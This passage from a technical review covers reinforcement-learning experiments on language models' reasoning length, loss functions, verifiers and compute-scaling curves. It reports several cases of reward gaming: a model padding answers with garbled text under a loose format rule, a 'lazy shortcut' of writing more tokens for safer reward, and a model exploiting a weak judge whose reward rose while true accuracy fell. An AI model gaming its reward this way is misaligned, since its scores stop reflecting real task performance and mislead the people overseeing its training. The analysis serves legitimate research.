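| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Liu and colleagues look at individual tokens. With division by length, each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token of the short one. Tang and colleagues look at whole responses under the token-level loss, where the long correct answer counts four times as much as the short correct one, but the long wrong answer also gets four times the total penalty of the short wrong one.

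In this group the effects cancel, so neither loss favors long or short responses overall. They no longer cancel when correct and wrong answers differ in length. If both correct answers have 800 tokens and both wrong ones have 200, the token-level loss gives the correct pair a total weight of 0.80, compared with 0.50 when each response's loss is divided by its length. If the wrong answers are the long ones, the token-level loss gives the wrong pair 0.80. Dividing by length weakens the signal from long responses, so responses lengthen more slowly when long ones tend to be right and shorten more slowly when long ones tend to be wrong.

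This would explain both results if long responses were mostly wrong in Qwen2.5-1.5B late in training and mostly right in the Ring model, whose base version tended to answer briefly. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the lengths of correct and wrong responses in the Ring runs.

It also suggests that the token-level loss favours long responses less than Tang and colleagues imply. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an update that correctly follows the gradient of the average reward must include a term for every token. Liu and colleagues derive their loss in this way. If length did not affect the chance of success, the updates from this loss that favour long responses and those that favour short ones would cancel on average. Ring's loss also reweights and clips the terms, so it follows the gradient only approximately.

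Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, expressed the difference in a formula. With rewards for right and wrong answers only, the two objectives are proportional to

token-level: T₊δ₊ − T₋δ₋

divided by length: δ₊ − δ₋

where T₊ and T₋ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong responses in a group, and δ₊ and δ₋ are the average contributions of their tokens, apart from the advantage. If wrong answers are twice as long as correct ones, the token-level loss gives the wrong side twice the weight.

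Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained with each of the two losses for 500 steps on two sets of problems. Neither loss was consistently better. Peak accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, differed by at most 1.3 points between the two, and accuracy at the last step by at most 2.7. At these model sizes, the choice of loss had little effect on accuracy, though it can greatly affect the length of the responses.

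*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the length bias in GRPO as modest, because correct and wrong responses roughly balance within each step. It finds a larger bias in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to each response as a whole.

### PPO on problems the model never solves

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar argument about PPO. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. At the end of a response, the difference between the actual reward and the prediction, R, passes back to earlier tokens, shrinking by a factor λ at each step. With the common setting λ = 0.95, these shares add up to about 20 times R. Averaged over a response of T tokens, the loss is therefore roughly

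loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ)) = −20R / T

For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 at 4,000. For a correct answer, R is positive, so the loss is lowest when the answer is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

Two problems weaken the derivation. First, a training step changes token probabilities rather than selecting the response with the lowest loss. Second, the theorem assumes that R has the same sign as the reward. If every answer earns −0.5, a well-trained value network should learn to predict −0.5, and R should shrink towards zero.

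Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems that it had never solved despite extensive sampling. Every response was wrong and earned a reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer as the loss fell. The growth therefore could not have come from rewarding better reasoning.

GRPO had the opposite effect on the same model, again with four problems from that benchmark, so the algorithm alone determined whether responses grew or shrank. All the advantages were zero, which left only the KL penalty, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller penalty. This may explain why the decline continued, but not how it started, because the penalty is zero while the model is identical to its reference.

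Fatemi and colleagues object to the argument about dividing by length because a longer response also adds more terms to the sum being divided. The objection holds for whole responses, which have equal weight in the table, but not for individual tokens. Their own account of GRPO reaches much the same conclusion by looking at the token that ends a response, which becomes less probable when the advantage is negative and more probable when it is positive.

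The PPO argument does not explain the growth in response length that Yeo and colleagues saw with their plain reward. They set λ to 1, and the argument predicts that long responses are hard to induce at that value, even when the answers are consistently wrong.

When Fatemi and colleagues trained the model on AIME problems that it could sometimes solve, accuracy rose and responses became shorter under both PPO and GRPO. They see this as support for their theory, but a simpler explanation is that more of the responses were correct. Before this training, the model's correct answers to MATH problems averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, so making correct answers more common would shorten the average even with a loss that ignored length.

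### The KL penalty

The KL penalty can affect response length. In PPO, it can accumulate over a long response, as DeepSeek observed. With the weight of 0.01 that Yeo and colleagues used, an average divergence of 0.01 per token would subtract 1 point over 10,000 tokens, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) offsets this penalty with a small bonus for length. Responses consistently became longer and more detailed with the bonus, while training without it worked only in some settings.

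In the Ring experiments, by contrast, removing the penalty made training unstable. Tang and colleagues used one program to generate responses and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Without the penalty, the difference kept growing, the model's choice of tokens became much less varied, and the reward eventually crashed. Training stayed stable with a penalty weight of only 0.0001.

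The KL penalty may therefore have helped in these runs partly by containing a numerical problem. A separate correction for the mismatch also made a large difference, as training without it collapsed within about 800 steps. Ring's later RL stages ran without a KL penalty, after self-distillation had narrowed the gap. Together with DAPO's results, this suggests that long reasoning does not require the penalty, although some training systems need it.

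### Format rules

Developers often reward a model for presenting its answer in a set format, so that a program can find and check it. Tang and colleagues compared two format rules in the 104-billion-parameter model. The loose rule required only tags around the reasoning. The strict rule also required tags around the answer and required the response to end properly right after them. Under the loose rule, length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat, because the model appended endless garbled text after its answer. The strict rule prevented this.

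Zeng and colleagues found that a strict formatting rule can also harm training. They gave a reward of −1 to any response that did not put its final answer in a box, so a correct answer without a box earned less than a wrong answer with one, which got 0. Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the rule reliably at first. Its responses lengthened rapidly without any gain in accuracy, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from the start, but later in training it lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter.

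Under Ring's strict rule, the model learned to stop, in a setup that scored format and correctness separately. The strict box rule instead scored many correct solutions below wrong ones, especially with a weak model. In both experiments, changing the format rule was enough to make length rise steeply without better reasoning.

### Rare tokens and four algorithms

PPO and GRPO limit how much one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the update, while a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens most, including those that would begin a check in a base model that rarely checks its work.

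Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms that handle the limit differently. Among them, DAPO raises the upper limit, CISPO keeps every token in the update and caps only its weight, and GSPO applies a single limit to the whole response.

| Algorithm | Growth in reward | Growth in length | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPO | fastest | fast | least stable |
| DAPO | faster than GRPO | fast | less stable than GRPO |
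| GRPO | slower | slower | more stable than CISPO and DAPO |
| GSPO | not ranked | little | kept its choice of tokens varied |

With CISPO and DAPO, the share of groups in which every response was wrong fell sooner, so the model had more useful examples to learn from. Faster growth in response length accompanied faster learning in these runs, but not in the runs with a loose format rule.

GSPO's result is harder to interpret because it also used a loss that gives every response equal weight. That loss, rather than the way GSPO limits updates, may be why its responses stayed short. Learning rate mattered much less, since tripling it from 1e-6 to 3e-6 hardly changed reward or length.

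### Longer answers to solved problems

Tang and colleagues explain length inertia, the continued growth of responses on problems the model already solves, as a lazy shortcut in which the model learns that writing more tokens is a safer way to earn rewards. Doubling the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled average length but raised reward only marginally, which is consistent with much of the growth being unnecessary.

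When a problem is fully solved, every advantage is zero, so it pushes the model towards neither longer nor shorter answers. The growth in answer length on these problems must therefore come largely from training on other problems. A model that learns to write more on hard problems may do so on all problems, since the reward for easy ones doesn't discourage it.

One remedy is to charge for length mainly on problems that the model usually solves. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested a reward of this kind:

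R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β · length · max(success rate, 1/G)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, the success rate is the share of correct responses to that problem, and G is the group size. The shortest correct response in a group now gets the highest reward, so the model learns to write less even from a group with no wrong answers.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with different penalties for the same number of steps. The best penalized version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response. The version trained with the token-level loss and no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens, and probably used more RL compute. However, choosing the best of several penalties on such a small test exaggerates the benefit of the penalty. With Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty did about as well as the best penalized ones, or slightly better.

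The extra tokens had some benefit. Nohara and colleagues also recorded whether the model's most common answer to each problem was correct. This measure kept improving as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning also made individual responses differ from the most common answer more often.

### Growth without better reasoning

The four unsolved olympiad problems show that a response can grow by thousands of tokens without any reward for better reasoning. To estimate how much of a reasoning model's length is unnecessary, Fatemi and colleagues gave two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a second round of RL with PPO on just eight MATH problems:

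| | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6,848 | 3,119 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5,249 | 3,149 | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Responses became 54% shorter in the smaller model and 40% shorter in the larger one, averaged over four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks and rose on a set of science questions. These models could therefore omit about half of their text with little loss of accuracy. They had learned their long CoT by imitation, so that fraction may differ in a model that developed it through RL.

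Zeng and colleagues' loss did not divide by length, so that division cannot explain the growth in response length they observed. Liu and colleagues also saw responses lengthen under their corrected loss while the reward was rising. Some of this growth probably came from longer solutions being right more often, as the theory of reweighting predicts.

The loss also cannot explain why base models trained in the same way developed different habits. Pressure towards length does not determine what a model writes, because repetition can lengthen a response just as well as a check that finds an error. In several of these runs, the extra text was repeated or garbled.

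Side effects of the loss may still help useful reasoning develop. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that training on wrong answers first makes the model write more, and the extra text sometimes leads to a correct answer, which RL then reinforces. On this view, responses get longer before the reasoning improves. One way to test this would be to train Mistral-Small-24B with and without division by length, and count checks and corrections as well as tokens throughout both runs.

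## Experiments on response limits, problem difficulty and answer checking

In RL on final answers, a model learns from a group of responses to the same problem only if some are rewarded and others are not. The response limit determines which long attempts can earn a reward, the difficulty of the problems determines how many groups contain both successes and failures, and the answer checker determines whether the reward goes to correct answers. The same model can therefore learn very different amounts in two runs with the same RL compute.

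### More room for the same number of responses

Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned on long CoT, with context windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, each shared by the prompt and the response. All three runs used the same number of training samples. The 8,000-token window gave better benchmark results than the 4,000-token one, as expected, but also better results than the 16,000-token one. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs more training to learn to use a larger window.

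The experiment does not test that explanation directly, because the 16,000-token run was not continued to see whether it caught up. That run probably already used more compute than the others, since its responses had room to be longer. The window size also changed the reward, because all three runs used the cosine reward, which depends on a response's length relative to the limit. With the reward values given earlier, a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens earns −5.0 under a limit of 6,000 tokens and −8.9 under a limit of 14,000. A larger window therefore both allows longer responses and pushes the model to write more when it is likely to be wrong.

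The Ring experiments suggest less benefit from long response limits. Doubling the limit nearly doubled the length of responses but added little reward. Tang and colleagues say the model wrote more on all questions instead of saving the extra room for difficult ones.

However, responses do not always grow to the token limit. In their survey of R1 replications, Zhang and colleagues note that responses settled at about 9,000 tokens in the Light-R1 project, under a limit of 24,000, and at about 5,000 in DAPO, under a limit of 16,000. DAPO also used a token-level loss, so a high limit combined with this loss does not guarantee that responses keep growing.

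The last stage of Ring's training gives a better idea of what the extra room is worth. Tang and colleagues sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, and trained one model on each level with its own limit and its own instruction about how much to write. The table gives the results on AIME 2025 and on the February 2026 round of HMMT, another student competition:

| Mode | Limit in training | Average tokens when tested | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2026 |
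|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 2,353 | 64.0% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 16,000 | 8,085 | 88.1% | 74.1% |
| High | 64,000 or more | 20,817 | 91.0% | 78.4% |

Going from low to medium added more than 20 points on both competitions. Going from medium to high added another 3 to 4 points and used more than two and a half times as many tokens. So a longer limit can lead to unnecessary text, but it can also allow solutions that need more tokens. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the problems need long solutions.

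### Responses that hit the limit

When a response is cut off at the length limit, developers can give it a reward of zero or leave it out of the update. Suppose a group of 16 has 4 correct responses, 4 wrong ones and 8 that hit the limit. If the 8 count as wrong, each gets an advantage of −0.58 and each correct response gets +1.73. If the developers leave them out, each correct response gets +1 and each wrong one −1, and the update neither encourages nor discourages the cut-off responses.

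Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used both methods in one training run. The developers first set a limit of 24,000 tokens to shorten overlong reasoning, and skipped responses that hit it. They argue that scoring so many unfinished responses as zero would punish long reasoning on hard problems and make training unstable. They then raised the limit to 32,000 and scored unfinished responses as zero to keep responses within it. In the final stage, they raised it to 40,000 to encourage longer reasoning, because the model was not making full use of the 64,000 tokens allowed in testing.

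Skipping cut-off responses does not always help. Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, tried it and saw no better progress in later training stages, when the response limit typically reached 32,000 tokens. The developers went back to counting cut-off responses as failures.

Length limits in RL usually penalize unfinished responses, but in SFT they can make responses longer by cutting the endings off training examples. *s1* (2025) compared fine-tuning on long solutions cut off at 4,096 tokens with fine-tuning on complete ones. The limit removed the end of 74% of the examples, so the model had few chances to learn to finish with an answer. On AIME 2024, it wrote an average of 20,721 tokens and scored 30%, compared with 6,984 tokens and 50% for the model trained on complete solutions. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), cut-offs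 of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens gave similar accuracy and response lengths, presumably because few examples exceeded 16,000 tokens.

### Raising the limit in stages

A low response limit early in training saves compute because the model generates fewer tokens per response. DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised its limit in stages. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared a staged run that started at 8,000 tokens with a run that started at 16,000. The staged run reached the same accuracy as the other about 500 steps after its limit went up.

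The early stage also shortened the model's reasoning. In tests with a 32,000-token limit, its average response on AIME 2024 fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy stayed about the same. The size of the drop probably depends on how long the model's responses were to begin with, since an 8,000-token limit would hardly affect a base model that answers in 500 tokens.

*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) used a single response limit of 64,000 tokens from the start for its 3-billion-parameter model. Gradually raising the limit had improved reasoning at a lower cost in an earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the approach was dropped because the damage from a low initial limit was hard to undo fully even after the limit went up. A later training stage shortened responses by favoring the shorter correct ones for each problem.

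The two experiences may be compatible. In the worked example from the theory section, a limit reversed the growth of long solutions only if it cut off more than 78% of them. A low limit should do little harm unless most of a model's correct solutions exceed it, in which case the harm should last. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped after its limit doubled, which fits this account. Before training, developers could measure the lengths of the model's correct responses to check how many would fit within the limit.

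### How many groups teach anything

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses includes at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For several success rates, this gives the following shares of useful groups:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
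| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

With larger groups, a larger share of groups is useful, but finding a rare success does not take fewer responses. At a success rate of 0.1%, a success takes 1,000 responses on average, regardless of group size. Tang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the group size. Learning was fastest per training step with groups of 32, but fastest in elapsed time with groups of 8.

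### Easy, medium and hard problems

Zeng and colleagues trained a weak base model, Mistral-7B, and a strong one, Qwen2.5-7B, on each of their three problem sets. Mistral did worse the harder the problems were. On the hard set, its responses became much longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen, in contrast, did worse and gave shorter responses the easier the problems were. On the easiest set, its responses got shorter during training.

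The scores of the two base models suggest why. Mistral solved 21.2% of grade-school problems and 4.2% of MATH problems before RL, while Qwen solved 88.2% and 64.6%. If every problem in a set were equally hard, these rates would give the following shares of useful groups with 8 responses per question, the number Zeng and colleagues sampled:

| | Grade-school problems | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
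| Mistral-7B | 85% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 97% |

These figures are rough. The hard set leaves out the two easiest levels of MATH, so Mistral's true share on that set was probably well below 29%.

A lack of useful groups can explain why Mistral did not improve on hard problems, but not why its responses grew, since groups without a success don't push length up or down. The growth may have come from the few groups that contained a success. A single correct response among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, even if it is long and incoherent and reaches the right number by luck. Weaker models probably owe a larger share of their successes to luck. Zeng and colleagues did not check how Mistral reached its rare correct answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

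Qwen's result fits the reweighting theory more directly. On grade-school problems, short solutions are right about as often as long ones, so RL does little to favor long ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the problems have to match what the base model can already do, and that a strong model needs harder problems for its reasoning to get longer. The experiment supports this general point, but it tested only one weak model and one strong one, so it doesn't establish a threshold. The problem sets also differ in type as well as difficulty, since the easy set is mostly everyday word problems and the hard set is mostly competition mathematics.

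The right problem difficulty changes during training, because problems that were hard at first become easy. Tang and colleagues say that too many easy problems waste compute and stall learning, and that difficulty should keep rising with the model's ability. They found that their model could solve 67.6% of the available mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, so a random selection would be mostly problems like these. Their main evidence is this distribution and their own training run, which improved further after they switched to harder problems. They don't compare that run with one that kept the easy problems.

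Easy problems still help a weak model learn. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' equation task, the model learned far more from a mixture of all difficulty levels than from the hardest level alone.

### Noisy questions from the web

Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer are easy to check but limited in number. To find more problems, Yeo and colleagues used WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers extracted from web pages. It covers more subjects but contains errors. They compared two ways of checking answers. A rule-based checker extracts a short answer and compares it with the reference. A model-based checker uses a language model, here Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to judge the response against the full reference solution.

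They used each checker on the full set of 462,000 questions and on a filtered set of 115,000. A question stayed in the filtered set if it had a short reference answer and QwQ-32B-Preview reached that answer in at least one of two attempts. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on QwQ's solutions to the filtered questions, then ran RL on 30,000 questions with 4 responses each:

| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
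|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.6% | 1.0% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| RL, all questions, rules | 45.4% | 3.3% | 25.9% | 35.1% |
| RL, all questions, model | 47.9% | 3.5% | 26.2% | 40.4% |
| RL, filtered questions, rules | 48.6% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 41.4% |
| RL, filtered questions, model | 47.9% | 3.8% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| SFT and RL on MATH problems | 59.4% | 4.0% | 25.2% | 34.6% |

The rule-based checker did worst on the unfiltered questions, where many answers are sentences or formulas that a simple comparison cannot match. The model-based checker did much better on these. After filtering, the two checkers were about equal on average, with the rule-based one slightly ahead. The choice of questions therefore mattered about as much as the choice of checker.

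Yeo and colleagues point out that the filter also removed questions that were too hard for QwQ. It presumably removed some with wrong reference answers too. Its benefit may therefore come partly from leaving easier questions. The two effects are hard to separate because a checker that rejects correct answers makes every problem look harder. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and the checker rejects half of its correct answers, the share of useful groups of 16 falls from 81% to 56%.

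Training on web questions improved results on the broader benchmarks, but the model trained on MATH problems remained more than 10 points ahead on MATH and slightly ahead on average. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it does not show whether a better answer checker makes the model check its own work and backtrack more.

### Rewards with deliberate errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to a reliable checker to see how many a model could tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. For some groups of 16 responses, they reversed every test result, counting passes as failures and failures as passes.

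Reversing a group's results reverses its advantages. If this happens to a share q of groups, the average signal is

(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A

where A is the advantage without errors. The signal gets weaker but keeps pointing the right way as long as q is below one half. The scores below are averages over two evaluations late in training, each on the same 90 problems:

| Share of groups reversed | Remaining signal | Score |
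|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 |

Error rates of up to 20% made almost no difference, although the uncertainty range at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Errors that affected individual responses or tests seemed to do more harm, because they change which responses in a group look better than others, and GRPO learns from those differences. At a 10% rate, the best scores with these errors were 0.854 to 0.864, compared with about 0.89 when errors affected a whole group alike. These comparisons rest on one or two runs per model.

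Random errors average out over many updates, so they also do less harm than the errors of a real checker. A real checker may make the same mistake every time, and the model can learn to exploit it. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge model, the reward from the judge kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 peak with real tests.

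Results from mathematics conflict on whether noisy rewards harm training. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, in which Qwen models improved even with incorrect rewards, and a 2026 response by Zhu and Kang, who found that noise does harm training.

The median response got shorter during training, both with correct rewards and with rewards reversed in 10% of groups. The models, Qwen3-8B and the similar-sized GLM4-9B, often began with long, repetitive reasoning full of "Alternatively" and "But wait", and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Learning to finish within the 4,096-token limit was an easy way to earn more reward. Plesner and colleagues did not measure how often responses hit the limit, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from finishing and how much from better programs.

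### Rewards from a rubric

In September 2026, some of the same researchers reported the opposite trend in length in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using a judge model to score each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In the legal and financial runs, average response length grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens, respectively, to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses.

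The two studies used the same 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO without a KL penalty, and similar response limits. They differed most obviously in their tasks and rewards. An unfinished program fails its tests, but unfinished legal advice can still meet most of the criteria, and longer advice has more chances to meet them. The learning rate and group size also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Plesner and colleagues also note that they can't distinguish useful detail from padding using their data.

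In one run on the medical questions, with LFM2-24B as the judge, the average response of the 1.7-billion-parameter model instead shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49. This judge agreed with stronger reference judges on only about half of the criteria, no better than chance. The 8-billion-parameter model did not collapse with the same judge, and its score on the hard medical questions rose from 0.16 to 0.21.

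A judge's agreement with the reference judges does not fully predict how well the model trained with it scores. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B agreed with the reference judges on 79% of criteria and Qwen3-8B on 77%. Yet Qwen3-8B scored 0.34 after training with Gemma as its judge and only 0.08 after training with a copy of itself as judge, half its score before training. In the self-judged run, its responses grew slowly or hardly at all, and Plesner and colleagues have not found the cause.

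## Compute curves and repeated sampling: what more RL buys

Most controlled RL experiments so far stopped after a few hundred steps, so they don't show what ten or a hundred times as much RL would do. Researchers have fitted curves to accuracy as RL compute grows. They have also sampled models hundreds of times per problem, before and after RL, to see whether training made new problems solvable. Both methods count correct answers, so they give only indirect evidence about long reasoning.

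### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted the pass rate in each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute in GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the curve reaches half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The pass rate is the average over 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 responses per problem.

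Suppose a model starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, steepness 1 | Pass rate, steepness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

With a steepness of 1, the first 10,000 GPU-hours add 20 points and the next 90,000 add only 16. Most fitted steepness values for mathematics were close to 2.

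The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek reports for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though on newer chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and found that it closely predicted the rest. According to the fit, the second 50,000 took the model from about 93% to 98% of the way between its starting level and its ceiling. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data. It implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65.

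### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

The standard recipe used a limit of about 14,000 tokens per response and a batch size of 768. The other runs in the table each changed one thing:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Response limit of about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
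| Batch size of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

When Khatri and colleagues repeated the standard run three times, the ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The gains from longer responses and larger batches are only slightly above 0.02.

The higher response limit raised the pass-rate ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to it. If the starting pass rate was between 0.20 and 0.45, the two fitted curves cross at roughly 25,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. A comparison that stopped before that point would favor the lower limit. This supports Yeo and colleagues' suggestion that their model needed more training to make use of a 16,000-token window.

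Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the smaller model while using a sixth of the RL compute. Its ceiling was 0.10 above that of the standard run. If the fits are right, no amount of extra RL with this recipe and these problems would let the smaller model catch up. The Ring comparison gave a similar result, but in both cases the larger model's pretraining was also different or used more compute.

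Numerical precision mattered most among the algorithmic choices. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, probably because it reduced the mismatch between the program that generates responses and the one that updates the model. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling considerably. The method of averaging the loss over tokens, the scaling of advantages, and the use of a length penalty mostly affected how fast the model learned.

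The two kinds of choice are harder to separate than the paper's summary suggests. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings and then reversed them one at a time, the ceilings all stayed within the margin of error, even after they restored DAPO's loss or the lower precision. Some choices may therefore raise the ceiling only by compensating for a weakness elsewhere in the recipe. Stability also matters, because a run that collapses never reaches its ceiling. Training usually became unstable when the length limit cut off 10 to 15% of responses.

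### Straight lines and forecasts

A simpler alternative has no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

When accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points, as in the curve OpenAI published for o1. The gains must eventually shrink because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. But a short stretch of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so if a run stops early, a straight line and an S-shaped curve may fit its results equally well.

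Cheng and colleagues tested both formulas on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained it once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code, fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts matched the results well on mathematics benchmarks and on the average score, and less well on coding and planning.

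On AIME 2024, the fitted slopes are about 3.9 points per doubling of compute for the mathematics run and 6.6 for the mixed one. Cheng and colleagues warn that these slopes describe the fitted range and that improvement may not continue at the same rate.

The fitted ceilings are much less dependable. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fits to the same data put the ceiling at 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200. For the mathematics run on 500 MATH problems, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. A run has to show clear signs of levelling off before its fitted ceiling means much, which is why Khatri and colleagues needed such long runs.

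### Smooth accuracy and sudden habits

These curves predict how often answers are correct, not how the model reasons. No published study appears to fit similar curves relating RL compute to response length or to the rate of a behavior such as backtracking. Zeng and colleagues plotted the rates of four behaviors over training for their base models but did not fit curves to them.

Khatri and colleagues could not have shown when long CoT begins, because they started RL only after fine-tuning the model on reasoning traces for about 32 billion tokens. They also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, because the pass rate rose quickly and irregularly there. Even in a run from a base model, a new behavior such as long CoT might first become common during those early hours.

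Average accuracy on a benchmark can rise smoothly even when a behavior appears suddenly on individual problems. In the worked example on reweighting, each round multiplied the odds of a long solution by 4.5. If long solutions start at one in 10,000, they stay below 1% through the third round, then rise from 4% after the fourth to 79% after the seventh. Plotted as a percentage, the rise looks sudden, although the odds grow at a constant rate. The behavior may start at different odds on different problems, in which case the jumps happen at different times and average accuracy climbs gradually.

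A habit can also spread without much effect on accuracy. If checking corrects the answer in 4% of the responses that contain it, then going from no responses with checking to half of them adds 2 points, which is no larger than the margin of error on Khatri and colleagues' ceilings. In Kou and colleagues' zero-RL runs, accuracy rose by a median of 43 points while "wait" stayed almost absent, so rising accuracy does not imply that a particular habit is spreading.

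DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to a real example, since its accuracy rose long before its use of "wait" did. But the late spike in "wait" roughly coincided with the higher response limit and a jump in accuracy.

### The case that RL only sharpens

A rising pass rate can mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or just that it solves the same ones more reliably. Researchers often call the second possibility sharpening, and they test for it with pass@k at large k. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up given enough attempts.

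Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions, including the DAPO model and several from Zeng and colleagues. The trained models did better on single attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Tests on code and on mathematics with images gave similar results. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

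A two-problem benchmark shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After RL it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 49.9% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

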